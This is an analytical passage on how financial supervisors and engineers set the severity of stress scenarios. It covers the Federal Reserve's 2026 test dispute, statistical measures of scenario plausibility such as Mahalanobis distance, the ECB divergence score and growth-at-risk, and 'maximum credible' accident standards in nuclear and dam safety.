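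Besides matching the odds, the proposal aims for scenarios that are severe enough, are credible to the public and investors, and don't make the economy's swings worse. All three principles come from experience. Before 2008, for example, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies, used tests that underestimated their risks. Research that the Federal Reserve cites concluded that this contributed to the companies' failure.

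The emergency stress test of early 2009 came close to a similar mistake. Its harsher scenario had unemployment reaching 8.9% by the end of the year, which was very severe compared with the previous quarter-century. Unemployment was already 8.5% by March, and it reached 10% in October. The test determined how much new capital banks had to raise, so a scenario that was too mild could have left some with too little. The Federal Reserve concluded that its guides must allow for values worse than any on record.

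This is a sensible lesson, but it is mainly about how the severity that counts as "1 in 25" depends on when one makes the estimate, rather than how rare recessions are in general. An 8.9% peak was a remote prospect given the history available in 2006, but fairly likely given the figures available in March 2009. The Federal Reserve recognises this and says it will choose harsher values if it judges that risks have built up in the financial system, and milder ones if they have receded.

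It also considers costs. Some research found that small and young businesses had less access to credit where the tested banks had a large market share. Other studies found that businesses mostly replaced the lost credit by borrowing elsewhere. A supervisor who chose a milder scenario because of the first finding would, like Hart, be stopping because of cost.

One part of the test does use frequencies. Banks with large trading businesses also face a global market shock, a sudden change in the prices of what they trade. The Federal Reserve can describe each price change as mild, moderate, large, severe or unprecedented, and define these words by percentiles of historical data. A "large" shock lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles, or between the 1st and 5th if the danger is a fall. A "severe" shock is more extreme, up to the worst on record. Unlike "serious possibility" in the intelligence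 report on Yugoslavia, these words have definitions that a bank can look up.

A percentile is hard to interpret unless the period it refers to is stated. According to the banks' trade associations, the 15% fall in American shares in the proposed market shock was roughly as bad as the worst 1% of months. A shock that bad would come about once every 100 months, or a little over eight years, which is much less extreme than "the 99th percentile" sounds.

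### The dispute over the 2026 scenario

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its proposed scenario for 2026 and, for the first time, asked for public comment before settling the figures. It received five comments. Six trade associations made the most detailed criticism in a joint letter, the Bank Policy Institute's *Request for Comment on Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test* (2025), which called aspects of the scenario "overly severe and implausible given current market dynamics".

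The associations used "implausible" in at least three of the senses distinguished in the second section. Some of their complaints were about precedent. In the scenario, the extra interest that companies with a middling credit rating pay, compared with the government, rose by 4.4 percentage points in three quarters, from 1.3 to 5.7. The largest three-quarter increase in the Federal Reserve's own data was 3.5 points, in 2008. Other complaints were about coherence, such as the objection that different markets moved together in combinations nobody had observed. Others were about likelihood in present conditions. The associations argued that financial firms had borrowed much less than before 2008, so a repeat of that year's credit panic was less likely.

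The associations made their strongest case about consistency. In the 2025 test, commercial property prices fell by 30%, 10 points less than the year before, because the Federal Reserve had taken into account that prices were already more than 10% below their peak. The proposed 2026 scenario had a 40% fall from almost the same starting level, and they asked what had changed. A supervisor who thought a 40% fall too harsh one year and appropriate the next, from the same starting point, should be able to point to new evidence about its odds or to a different aim.

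The letter didn't give a probability for the whole scenario or explain how unlikely a scenario must be to count as implausible. The associations did use a probability on one narrow point, the market shock's 20% cut to dividends expected over the next year. They calculated that a cut matching the 1-in-100-month fall in share prices would be about 10%. That made their complaint much easier to assess, because the Federal Reserve could check the figure or explain why dividends needed a rarer shock. It is hard to know what evidence would settle the broader question of whether a scenario is "overly severe".

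The associations also showed how quickly shocks grow at the highest percentiles. They applied the Federal Reserve's statistical method to an index of the cost of insuring safer companies' debt and found that the proposed shock, about 1.3 percentage points, was at the 94th percentile. The shock was 2.1 points at the 97th percentile, 2.9 at the 98th and 4.7 at the 99th. Moving from the 98th to the 99th halves the probability and increases the shock by about 60%. The associations presented this as a reason to limit the Federal Reserve's discretion. It is equally a reason to publish the percentile, since two officials who disagree about the size of a shock may disagree much less about its probability than they think.

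The banks asked for a milder test on the grounds that the scenario was implausible, but cost was at least part of their reason. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, though only the claim about plausibility can be checked against the history of recessions.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept the scenario largely as it was. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) confirmed the 10% peak in unemployment and increased the fall in share prices from the proposed 54% to 58%. The Board also reduced some of the shocks to securities and commodities. It replied to comments that recessions differ, and that a test should look forward and may include events that have never happened. It explained that it had set the variables in the upper third of their ranges because that gave an appropriate overall severity for making sure that large banks could keep lending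 in a severe recession.

History partly supports the banks on shares. The scenario puts 67% of the fall in the first quarter, so shares lose about 39% in three months. The worst calendar quarter since the war was in 1974, when they lost about 26%. The Federal Reserve answered that past falls had also been concentrated in a short time, citing 1962, when 88% of the fall came in a single quarter. But that fall was much smaller overall. Deep falls and sudden falls each have precedents, but the Federal Reserve conceded that a fall that is both may never have occurred.

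The supervisor could have defended the scenario without claiming that it was plausible. It could have said that a 39% fall in share prices in three months is very unlikely, perhaps a 1-in-200-year event, but that large banks should be able to survive it because their failure would do so much harm. Or it could have said that the fall stands in for many other shocks that would cost banks as much, which is close to its statement that no single scenario can cover every contingency. Instead, it mostly answered the charge of implausibility by citing history and its principle of "conservatism", and neither side learned whether they disagreed about the odds.

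The June results complicated the claim that the scenario was too severe. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the Federal Reserve reformed the system in 2020. Banks' losses determine their capital requirements, and those losses can be fairly modest even when share prices fall by an unprecedented amount, because they also depend on what the banks own, what they earn and how the Federal Reserve models the effects.

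The Federal Reserve voted in February to keep banks' existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could use models that the public had commented on, so the 2026 stress test didn't determine them. Michael Barr, one of the Fed's governors, dissented. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he objected to leaving requirements at outdated levels and repeated an earlier warning that inviting comments on the models would make the tests stagnate.

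### What the Federal Reserve adopted

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and, from 2028, to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules broadly match the 2025 proposals and include an updated framework for designing scenarios, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements with little effect on their overall level. Barr cast the only vote against, warning that the changes would significantly weaken the tests.

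More openness makes the judgment behind a scenario easier to challenge. If officials have to explain each year why commercial property falls by 40% and not 30%, they are more likely to notice when they don't have a reason. But most commenters are banks and their associations, which will rarely object that a scenario is too mild. The Federal Reserve didn't give way on the main figures in the dispute over 2026, but one case isn't enough to show how it will respond to the same pressure every year.

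The 2025 proposal acknowledged that predictability also has a drawback, because banks that can foresee a scenario might rearrange their holdings to do well in it without reducing their actual risk. The proposal would also delete a paragraph on risks of uncertain significance from the policy on scenario design, and it acknowledged that this would make it harder to test for new dangers. A bank's worst year may well come from something that wasn't in the last twelve recessions, so the bank could be unprepared even if the estimated probability of a 10% unemployment rate is accurate.

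Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official at the campaign group Better Markets, drew the more radical conclusion that the Federal Reserve should stop using the test to set capital requirements and treat it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. A supervisor looking for weaknesses can try falls of 40%, 60% and 80% in share prices and learn something from each, but someone would still have to set a capital requirement.

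### Supervisors who state a return period

Some supervisors have specified a frequency. The Financial Services Authority, which regulated British banks until 2013, told them to plan their capital for the kind of recession that occurs once in 25 years. American unemployment has reached 10% almost exactly that often. Over a five-year capital plan, a 1-in-25-year recession has an 18% chance of happening at least once, and a bank with just enough capital to survive it would have nearly the same chance of facing a worse one.

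The Reserve Bank of New Zealand was similarly explicit during the pandemic. In 2020 it tested banks against a scenario in which unemployment rose to 13.4% and property prices fell by 37%, which it described as a 1-in-50 to 1-in-75-year event. It also ran a harsher scenario, with unemployment at 17.7%. A range expresses the estimate better than a single number would, but it must still rest largely on judgment or on other countries' experience, because New Zealand's main unemployment series began only in 1986 and had peaked at about 11%. Since the Reserve Bank stated its estimate, critics can at least dispute it, for example by arguing that a small economy dependent on trade and tourism faces such a slump more often.

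The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority requires insurers to hold enough capital for a loss expected no more than once in 200 years, but it has usually described its stress tests of banks as "severe but plausible". This may be partly because insurers have long records of storms and claims from which to estimate a probability. But most records are far too short to show how large a 1-in-200-year loss would be, so the difference probably also reflects insurers' habit of stating odds and banks' habit of describing scenarios.

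The Bank of England takes a third approach and compares its scenarios with past crises. It described the scenario in its 2022–23 test as more severe overall than the global financial crisis. Most people have some idea of what 2008 was like, so this comparison is easier to grasp than a return period. But it is difficult to convert into a return period, because Britain has had very few banking crises on that scale and the count depends on whether one includes other rich countries, such as Sweden and Finland in the early 1990s.

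Single variables can also mislead. The 8.5% unemployment in the Bank's 2025 scenario isn't especially rare. British unemployment was above that level for much of the 1980s, passed it again in the early 1990s and reached it in 2011. That is three episodes in the 55 years since the monthly series began in 1971, so judged by unemployment alone, the scenario would be roughly a 1-in-18-year event. Adding the scenario's high interest rates, falling house prices and shrinking trade makes it much rarer, but the comparison with 2008 doesn't show how much rarer. To find out, a bank would have to decide which of these things it feared most, then count how often something at least as costly had happened.

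## Measuring the odds a scenario implies

Counting past episodes gives rough odds for a change in a single variable, such as unemployment reaching 10%. It doesn't work for a whole scenario, because no past recession combined exactly the same movements in unemployment, share prices, interest rates and other variables. To estimate the odds of the combination, researchers use a statistical model to calculate how unusual a supervisor's published scenario is. The main methods are the Mahalanobis distance, a divergence measure that economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) applied to Europe's scenarios in November 2025, and growth-at-risk, which estimates how bad economic growth might get.

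### Distance from the average

The simplest measure of how unusual a single number is, such as a 5-point rise in unemployment, is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. The Mahalanobis distance, d, extends this to several variables and takes account of how they usually move together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of values in the scenario and μ the list of their averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how closely each pair moves together. For two variables, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

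d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that yearly changes in unemployment and in share prices have a correlation of −0.5, so shares tend to fall when unemployment rises. If unemployment rises by 2 standard deviations and shares fall by 2, d² is (4 − 4 + 4) / 0.75, or 5.3. If both rise by 2, d² is (4 + 4 + 4) / 0.75, or 16.

If the variables follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the chance of a point at least as far out is e^(−d²/2). This is 7% for the first scenario and 0.03% for the second. The second is about 200 times rarer, even though each variable moves by the same amount in both.

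The chance also depends on the number of variables. The yearly d² averages 2 with two variables and 8 with eight, because each variable adds its own variation. With eight variables, d² has a 4% chance of being at least 16.

However, "at least as far out" doesn't mean "at least as bad". The 7% includes booms in which unemployment falls and shares soar. For the same scenario and the same model, different definitions give quite different odds:

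| What counts as at least as extreme | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| At least as far from the average in any direction | 7% |
| A loss at least as large, for a bank that is equally exposed to higher unemployment and lower share prices | 1% |
| Unemployment up by at least 2 standard deviations and shares down by at least 2 | 0.4% |

The second row is the exceedance probability a bank would normally care about. It depends on what the bank owns, so nobody can calculate it from the scenario alone.

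### Searching for the worst loss

A bank can also choose a limit, k, on the Mahalanobis distance and look for the most damaging scenario within it, as Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) propose in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. The scenarios within this limit form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions in which the variables usually move together. A computer searches the ellipsoid for the scenario with the lowest expected profit. Raising k makes this worst case more severe and less plausible.

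They tried the method on €1 million of loans to 100 borrowers, each with a 2% chance of default. The expected profit was about €16,000. A 3% fall in GDP, a scenario that a bank might pick by hand, lay 5.42 standard deviations from the average. The table compares it with the worst scenario at the same distance.

| Currency of the loans | Expected profit if GDP falls by 3% | Expected profit in the worst scenario at the same distance |
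|---|---|---|
| Euros | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Swiss francs | €15,950 | −€98,101 |

The fall in GDP hardly affected the loans in francs, but a sharp rise in the franc ruined them by increasing the amount that borrowers owed in euros. The resulting loss was larger than the 8% of capital that regulations required the bank to hold against the loans. A bank that tested only the fall in GDP would have chosen an extremely unusual but nearly harmless scenario. Budnik's *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios* raises a similar concern about tests of the whole banking system, where a few hand-picked scenarios can miss a dangerous possibility or cause alarm about a very implausible one. It therefore examines a wide range of scenarios consistent with past shocks.

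Earlier versions of the worst-case search fixed the probability inside the ellipsoid, for example at 95%, instead of its radius. This makes the worst loss depend on how many variables a manager uses, although fixing the probability sounds more natural. Suppose two managers assess the same portfolio of bonds in ten foreign currencies. Its value depends on the ten exchange rates and on two sets of interest rates in each currency. One manager describes each set with seven numbers, for bonds of different lengths, and the other with fifteen, so the first has 150 variables and the second 310. To contain 95% of outcomes, the ellipsoid needs a radius of about 13.4 with 150 variables and 18.8 with 310. The second manager therefore searches further out and finds a worst loss 1.4 times as large for the same portfolio.

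Breuer and colleagues avoid this by fixing the radius. It's easiest to see why this works when losses are proportional to the movements in the variables and those movements are normal. The total loss is then also normal, however many variables go into it, and the worst loss within a radius of k is k standard deviations of the total loss. For both managers, the chance of a larger loss is 2.3% if k is 2 and 0.13% if k is 3. For portfolios whose losses rise steeply after a certain point, such as the loans in francs, the radius doesn't convert so simply into a probability. Either way, the bank still has to choose k, and that choice plays the same role as the threshold t in the five-step argument.

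The method also helps when a scenario specifies only some of the variables. Breuer and colleagues report a proof that the scenario is most plausible if every other variable takes its expected value given the specified ones. In the two-variable example, if unemployment rises by 2 standard deviations, share prices are expected to fall by 1, and d² is 4 if they do. If the scenario writer leaves share prices unchanged, d² rises to 5.3, the same as if they had fallen by 2. So "everything else stays the same" can be a fairly extreme assumption.

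### Rare events and the shape of the tail

A 3% fall in GDP is a 5.42-standard-deviation event. With a normal distribution, the chance of a fall at least that large is about 1 in 34 million a year. But the method also permits distributions with heavier tails, which give extreme events more probability. With one common choice, a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, the chance is about 1 in 1,300. Risk.net's *EU’s 2020 stress tests are toughest to date* reports that the European Union's output fell by 5.7% over the global financial crisis. That makes the 1 in 34 million figure very hard to believe, though one crisis isn't enough to establish that 1 in 1,300 is right.

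The same problem affects the best-known attempt to test the Federal Reserve's scenarios in this way. In *Severe but plausible*, Gavell, Kulasekaran and Kritzman (2022) pointed out that the Federal Reserve had called its scenarios severe but plausible without offering a way to measure plausibility. They calculated the scenarios' Mahalanobis distances and first found, using conventional statistical assumptions, that the scenarios were "not even remotely plausible". They then worked out the smallest changes that would make the scenarios marginally plausible under a normal distribution.

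They then reassessed the same scenarios using a distribution based on historical data instead of the normal distribution. The scenarios looked more plausible, and adding data from the Covid-19 pandemic made them look more plausible still. The same scenarios could therefore support a banker's argument for a milder test under the normal distribution or a supervisor's defense of the existing test under the historical one.

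The second pass is more convincing, because economic data contain more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. The effect of the pandemic is harder to interpret. Including an extreme year like 2020 in the sample increases the estimated standard deviations, and if it doubles one of them, a 6-standard-deviation move becomes a 3-standard-deviation move. Whether this corrects or distorts the estimate depends on whether 2020 belongs in the reference class. The Federal Reserve leaves it out when describing how much unemployment rises in severe recessions.

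The assumed tails also affect which combinations of shocks seem natural. In *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, Glasserman, Kang and Kang estimate the most likely values of other variables when one variable is under severe stress. Their theoretical results depend on the type of tail, so a correlation measured in ordinary years may be a poor guide to a crisis.

Banks complain that the Federal Reserve combines too many shocks in its stress test. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argues in *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve’s 2026 Global Market Shock* that it isn't empirically plausible for all the extreme shocks in the market part of the test to happen together. The evidence on combinations is more favourable to the Federal Reserve in the main part of the test, which covers the whole economy. *Evaluating Empirical Regularities in Variable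 Comovement in Stress Test Scenarios* (Afanasyeva, Bassett and colleagues, 2025), by five Federal Reserve economists, compares the average severe scenario from 2014 to 2025 with what happened after mid-2008. In both, unemployment followed nearly the same path and commercial property fell by about 35%. Shares fell by about 50% in the scenario and 40% in reality, but expected share-price volatility peaked lower in the scenario.

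They then used data from 1971 to 2019 to estimate a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. They simulated a sudden increase in the extra interest that companies with a middling credit rating pay. In the model, unemployment rose by about 4 percentage points to 10.3% after six quarters, almost exactly as in the average scenario. Commercial property prices fell by only about 20%, compared with 35% in the scenario, though a 35% fall was within the wider range of the model's estimates. The economists suggest that the model underestimates this fall because property cycles are longer than ordinary business cycles.

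This is good evidence that the scenarios are coherent, but it doesn't show how likely they are overall. Afanasyeva and colleagues chose the size of the initial shock to match 2008. In the formula P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), they tested whether high unemployment and falling prices would follow from a credit shock (P(B given A)), but not how often a credit shock that large occurs (P(A)).

### The European Central Bank's divergence measure

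Figueres and colleagues measure a whole scenario at once. They use a vector autoregression with eight variables for each euro-area country, including output, unemployment, interest rates, and house and share prices. Each quarter, eight shocks, one for each variable, move the economy away from the model's prediction. A three-year scenario, at 12 quarters, therefore involves 96 shocks per country.

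By default, each shock in the model averages zero. The researchers shift these averages to reproduce the official forecast, then shift them further to reproduce the adverse scenario. The divergence measure expresses the distance between the two sets of shocks as the bias of a coin. A score of 0.5, a fair coin, means the adverse scenario requires no further shift, while a score close to 1, a coin that nearly always lands heads, means it requires a very large one.

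The European scenario for 2020 scored 0.81, the 2021 scenario slightly higher, the 2023 scenario about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario about 0.90. These scores aren't probabilities of the scenarios, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean the scenario has a 90% or a 10% chance of happening.

The researchers treat plausibility as likelihood, and here they use the score to measure both implausibility and severity. They suggest 0.8 as a sensible minimum for a scenario that is "severe, but plausible", partly because the economists who devised the measure had called a scenario with a score of 0.83 "unlikely but not completely implausible". A scenario that scores below the minimum is too mild. The researchers don't suggest a maximum, so the score can't yet be used to reject a scenario as too remote.

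To help readers interpret the scores, they add in a note that a single shock of 3.5 standard deviations would score 0.67 and one of 10 standard deviations would score 0.9. The 2025 scenario also scores 0.9, though nobody would call a shock of 10 standard deviations plausible. With a normal distribution, the chance that a given shock is at least that large in the harmful direction is about 1 in 10²³.

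The explanation lies in how the measure averages over the 96 shocks. If the shocks are normal and the scenario changes their averages but not their spread, the score q is

q = ½ × [1 + √(1 − e^(−D²/n))]

where n is the number of shocks and D² is the sum of the squares of all the shifts, in standard deviations. With n = 96, the formula reproduces both figures in the note. D is 10 if a single shock shifts by 10, but also if all 96 shift by about 1.02 each, so the score is 0.9 in both cases. The table uses the formula to translate the scores. It is only a guide, since the ECB's model has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

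| Score | Equivalent single shock, in standard deviations | Shift in each shock if all 96 shift equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (example in the note) | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.81 (2020 scenario) | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 (2025 scenario) | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.93 (2023 scenario) | 11.4 | 1.2 |

A shift of one standard deviation in each shock sounds much milder than a single shock of ten. In an ordinary three-year period, the shocks typically stray about that far from zero, some up and some down, and the chance that their D² is at least 100 is 37%. But it would be extraordinary for every shock to move in the direction the scenario requires. The chance that the shocks add up to at least 10 standard deviations in one specified direction is again about 1 in 10²³. So the same score can correspond to a probability of 37% or practically zero, depending on which other outcomes count as at least as extreme.

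A bank would want to know how likely it is to lose at least as much as in the scenario. Neither figure measures that, because the shocks have to reproduce the scenario's path for all eight variables, including details that hardly affect the bank.

The averaging causes another problem. Suppose someone adds eight variables to the model, and the scenario requires no unusual movement in them. The number of shocks doubles to 192 while D stays at 10, and the score drops from 0.90 to 0.82. The scenario is no milder, but it now scores about the same as the one for 2020. Breuer's two bond managers had a similar problem with extra variables. The ECB's comparison between years avoids it by using the same eight variables and the same 12 quarters each time, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

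### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk is easier to interpret because it gives an actual probability for a single variable, economic growth. An ordinary forecast gives the average outcome expected in current conditions, while growth-at-risk also estimates bad outcomes, such as the level that growth has a 10% chance of falling below.

In *How severe are European regulatory stress test scenarios?* (2026), Pietro Dallari and Luca Gattini of the European Investment Bank applied the method to a decade of scenarios from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which runs the EU-wide stress test. The EBA's guidelines require scenarios to be severe and plausible but do not specify how to assess their overall severity. Dallari and Gattini found that the adverse scenario lay "below the 10th percentile threshold" in every round except 2021 and 2023.

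Dallari and Gattini's earlier draft, *Macrofinancial stress-testing*, explains how they calculate this threshold. They apply quantile regression to quarterly euro area data from 1986 to 2024. For the 10th percentile, the regression finds the line relating current conditions to later growth that leaves about a tenth of past outcomes below it. It does this by penalising a miss nine times as heavily when growth is below the line as when it is above. They repeat this for several other percentiles up to the 90th, then fit a smooth curve through the results to get a probability for every possible growth rate.

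The threshold is the 10th percentile of total growth over the next three years. A scenario below it has worse growth than the model's 1-in-10 outcome. If we treat successive three-year periods as separate, an outcome at the threshold has a return period of 30 years, which is close to the 1-in-25-year recession that British banks once had to plan for. But "below the 10th percentile" could mean just below it or far below it, so the draft's estimates of the actual chance are more useful:

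| Stress test | Euro-area growth over three years in the adverse scenario | 10th percentile of forecast growth | Chance of growth worse than the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −2.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 2016 | −1.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2018 | −2.4% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 2021 | −3.6% | −3.0% | 8.5% |
| 2023 | −5.9% | −2.6% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | −6.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

By these figures, the 2025 scenario describes roughly a 1-in-175-year event. Severity and probability need separate columns because a more severe scenario isn't always less likely. The 2021 scenario had a deeper recession than the 2018 one but was more than twice as likely, since the EBA published it when Europe was in the middle of the pandemic.

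These estimates look more precise than they are. The data cover 39 years, which contain only 13 separate three-year periods, too few to show directly whether an outcome has a 1.7% or a 3.5% chance. The draft estimates percentiles only between the 10th and the 90th, so every probability in the last column comes from the part of the curve below the 10th percentile. A different type of curve could fit the same percentiles and give noticeably different odds of a severe recession.

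The choice of starting conditions can matter even more. For the 2021 scenario, the 8.5% estimate uses data from the last quarter of 2020. Using the average of the first three quarters instead, which included the first lockdowns, raised the estimate to 83.1%. What had looked like a fairly unlikely recession now looked milder than the model's typical forecast. The euro area actually grew by about 10% over the next three years. The same change in starting conditions made little difference for the rounds before the pandemic. In 2014, for example, it raised the estimate from 2.1% to 2.8%.

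The results also depend on which variables the model includes. A small version with only output and an index of financial stress gives almost the same three-year risk in every year, with no warning of any recession. A larger version adds interest rates, credit, house prices and other variables. It gives some warning of the 2007–2013 slump, but also signals danger in the early 2000s and in 2017, when no such slump followed. The estimates in the table are medians from four models, including these two.

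The two papers give different results for the 2023 scenario, although the same two researchers wrote both. In the draft, the scenario was far below the 10th percentile, with a 2.4% chance of worse growth. In the 2026 paper, it is one of the two exceptions, so the chance was apparently around 10% or higher in at least some versions of the model. In *How Severe Are Euro Area Regulatory Stress Test Scenarios?*, Dallari (2026) released a dataset in May for a further version of the study. It begins in 1980 instead of 1986, which brings the number of separate three-year periods to 15.

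### Comparing the scenarios for 2023 and 2025

Europe's last two scenarios are a good test of the methods because several researchers have compared them. Figueres and colleagues compared them in four ways. Besides the divergence measure, they calculated a historical score, adapted from a method the Federal Reserve (2017) published for its own scenarios. A variable scores 0 if its worst value matches the average of past mild recessions and 100 if it matches the most severe one.

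The ECB also used its own version of growth-at-risk. Dallari and Gattini's version starts from economic conditions before the scenario begins, while the ECB's takes the scenario's financial turmoil as given and estimates how bad growth might then be. It therefore measures P(B given A), the chance of the recession once the turmoil has happened, rather than the chance of both happening.

Their last check takes debt into account. Households and companies with large debts cut their spending more sharply when something goes wrong, so a given shock does more damage. The euro area had less of this risk at the start of 2025 than in 2023, so it would have taken larger shocks to cause an equally deep recession.

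| Method | What it measures | Which scenario is more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Total growth | Size of the fall in output | 2025 |
| Historical score | Variables compared with past recessions | 2023 |
| Divergence measure | Shift in shocks needed to match all eight variables | 2023 |
| ECB's growth-at-risk | Output, given the scenario's financial turmoil | 2025 |
| ECB's check for debt | Shocks needed, given the level of risk at the start | 2025 |
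| Dallari and Gattini's growth-at-risk | Chance of worse growth, given conditions at the start | 2025 |

The four methods that rate the 2025 scenario as less likely consider only output, which fell slightly more in that scenario. The other two also include variables such as unemployment and share prices, so the 4–2 count does not settle which scenario was less likely. The answer depends on whether "at least as bad" refers to output or to the whole economy, and on whether to account for how fragile the economy was at the time.

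An implied probability therefore depends on the model used to calculate it, including its variables, its data and the shape of its tails. A critic can attribute that probability to a supervisor only if the supervisor accepts the model. If the critic says that the 2025 scenario implies a 1.7% chance over three years, the supervisor can reply that the model leaves out trade wars, or that the 1980s are no guide to the 2020s.

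Although models disagree, some probabilities are more reasonable than others. Both versions of Dallari and Gattini's study put the chance of growth worse than in the 2025 scenario below 10%, so a supervisor who thought it was higher would have to argue that the euro area had become much riskier. A supervisor who thought it was one in a million would be assuming something close to a normal distribution, and would have to explain why Europe's output fell almost as far after 2008.

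## "Maximum credible" events in nuclear, earthquake, dam and emergency planning

Engineers and emergency planners also have to decide how bad an event to prepare for. For decades, many of them used a label instead of a probability, such as the "maximum credible" accident or earthquake, the "probable maximum" rainfall or the "reasonable worst case". In each of the four fields, someone later attached a probability to the label or found that it covered several very different probabilities.

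### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a nuclear reactor in the United States had to describe the worst accident it considered credible and estimate how much radiation people nearby would receive. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors, had no standard assumptions for this. *Petition for Rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) quotes a 1959 report in which the AEC's director of licensing complained that applicants' estimates varied widely, mostly because engineers' judgments differed. Some people also called the accident the "maximum probable" or "maximum hypothetical" accident, although "probable" and "hypothetical" suggest very different odds.

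*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) set out a standard calculation for the AEC. It defined the maximum credible accident as one at least as hazardous as any other "considered credible during the lifetime of the facility". For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a complete break in a major pipe. The cooling water escapes as steam, the fuel melts, and about 15% of the radioactivity gets into the reactor building. The building stays intact and leaks only 0.1% of its contents a day. The company had to own or control enough land that someone standing at the boundary for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem, then the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers.

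DiNunno and colleagues called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly small", although they thought the technology too new for anyone to put numbers on all the factors that affected safety. They quoted an earlier report from Brookhaven National Laboratory in which some experts had refused to estimate the probability, because they thought a number for something so uncertain had no meaning, and others had reluctantly given one. All of them agreed that the probability was exceedingly low, so even those who refused to give a figure had set a rough upper bound in words.

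The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) used "credible" to separate the pipe break from anything worse, such as the same accident in a building that had burst open. In its 1962 *Reactor Site Criteria*, the AEC acknowledged that worse accidents were "conceivable, although highly improbable". Partly for this reason, it required reactors to be some distance from any town of more than about 25,000 people. The 1961 draft was blunter, stating the objective that even an accident "not normally considered credible" should not kill a catastrophic number of people. Several commenters objected to this wording, and the AEC removed it from the final version. But the AEC still took some precautions against accidents it had declared not credible, which makes sense only if "not credible" meant very unlikely rather than impossible.

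Another comment sent to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1961 pointed out that less serious accidents might matter more when choosing a site because they were more likely. Checking this would have required an estimate of how much more likely they were.

### Adding up small probabilities

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, did give numbers for accidents that start outside a plant, such as an explosion on a nearby railway or a cloud of toxic gas. Its *Evaluation of Potential Accidents* (1981) requires a plant's design to cover every type of accident with more than about a 1 in 10 million chance per year of exposing people to more radiation than permitted. Because data on such events are scarce, reviewers can also accept an estimate of about 1 in a million if there are good reasons to think the true chance is lower. The NRC had therefore published its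 threshold, t in the five-step argument.

Publishing a threshold also let reviewers add up risks. In the NRC's example, a factory, a railway, a road and a shipping route near a nuclear plant each have about a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an explosion stronger than the plant can withstand. A reviewer could accept any one of them, but together they come to about 4 in 10 million, which may be enough to require a stronger building. A planner who dismisses each scenario as "not credible", without giving it a probability, cannot calculate this combined risk.

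A rate of 1 in 10 million a year is too low to confirm by observation, and the NRC acknowledged that reviewers would need to use judgment. Even so, a licensing decision has depended on a threshold of this kind.

### The jets over Skull Valley

In 1997 a group of electricity companies called Private Fuel Storage applied to keep spent nuclear fuel in up to 4,000 steel and concrete casks in Skull Valley, Utah. F-16 fighter jets from a nearby base flew down the valley about 7,000 times a year. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (2003) used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's threshold for this site, 1 in a million a year, to determine whether a crash into the casks was a "credible" accident.

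The standard estimate depends on the F-16 crash rate per mile flown, the number of flights past the site, the site's size as a target and the width of the flight corridor. The companies wanted to add a fifth factor because they expected a pilot in trouble to steer away from the casks before ejecting. The three judges found too little proof of this. Without the fifth factor, the probability was about 4 in a million, according to The Spokesman-Review. The judges therefore considered the crash credible and blocked the licence.

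For the estimate to fall below the threshold, pilots would have had to avoid the casks in more than three quarters of the crashes that would otherwise have hit them. The two sides could call witnesses on how pilots behave just before they eject. It's hard to imagine what evidence they would have presented if the question had only been whether a crash was "plausible".

The companies then tried to show that most crashes would do no serious harm. After 16 days of closed hearings, the board found by two votes to one that the probability of a crash fast and steep enough to break open a fuel canister was below 1 in a million a year (NRC 2005). If crashes happen at a rate of 4 in a million a year, fewer than a quarter of them would break a canister. The board applied the same threshold as in the earlier decision, but counted only crashes that would break a canister instead of every crash into the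 site. In September the NRC rejected Utah's final appeals and authorised the licence by three votes to one (NRC 2005).

### One earthquake rule, very different odds

Dam engineers have traditionally used the maximum credible earthquake. *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2014), a draft from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees private hydroelectric dams in the United States, describes it as the scenario that can "reasonably be expected to produce the largest seismic demand". To find it, engineers list the faults near the dam, estimate the largest earthquake each could produce, and calculate which would shake the dam hardest.

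Earthquakes of the same magnitude and at the same distance don't all shake the ground equally, so the calculation gives a range of shaking levels. For important dams, engineers often use the 84th percentile, one standard deviation above the median. About one "maximum credible" earthquake in six would therefore shake the dam harder than its designers assumed.

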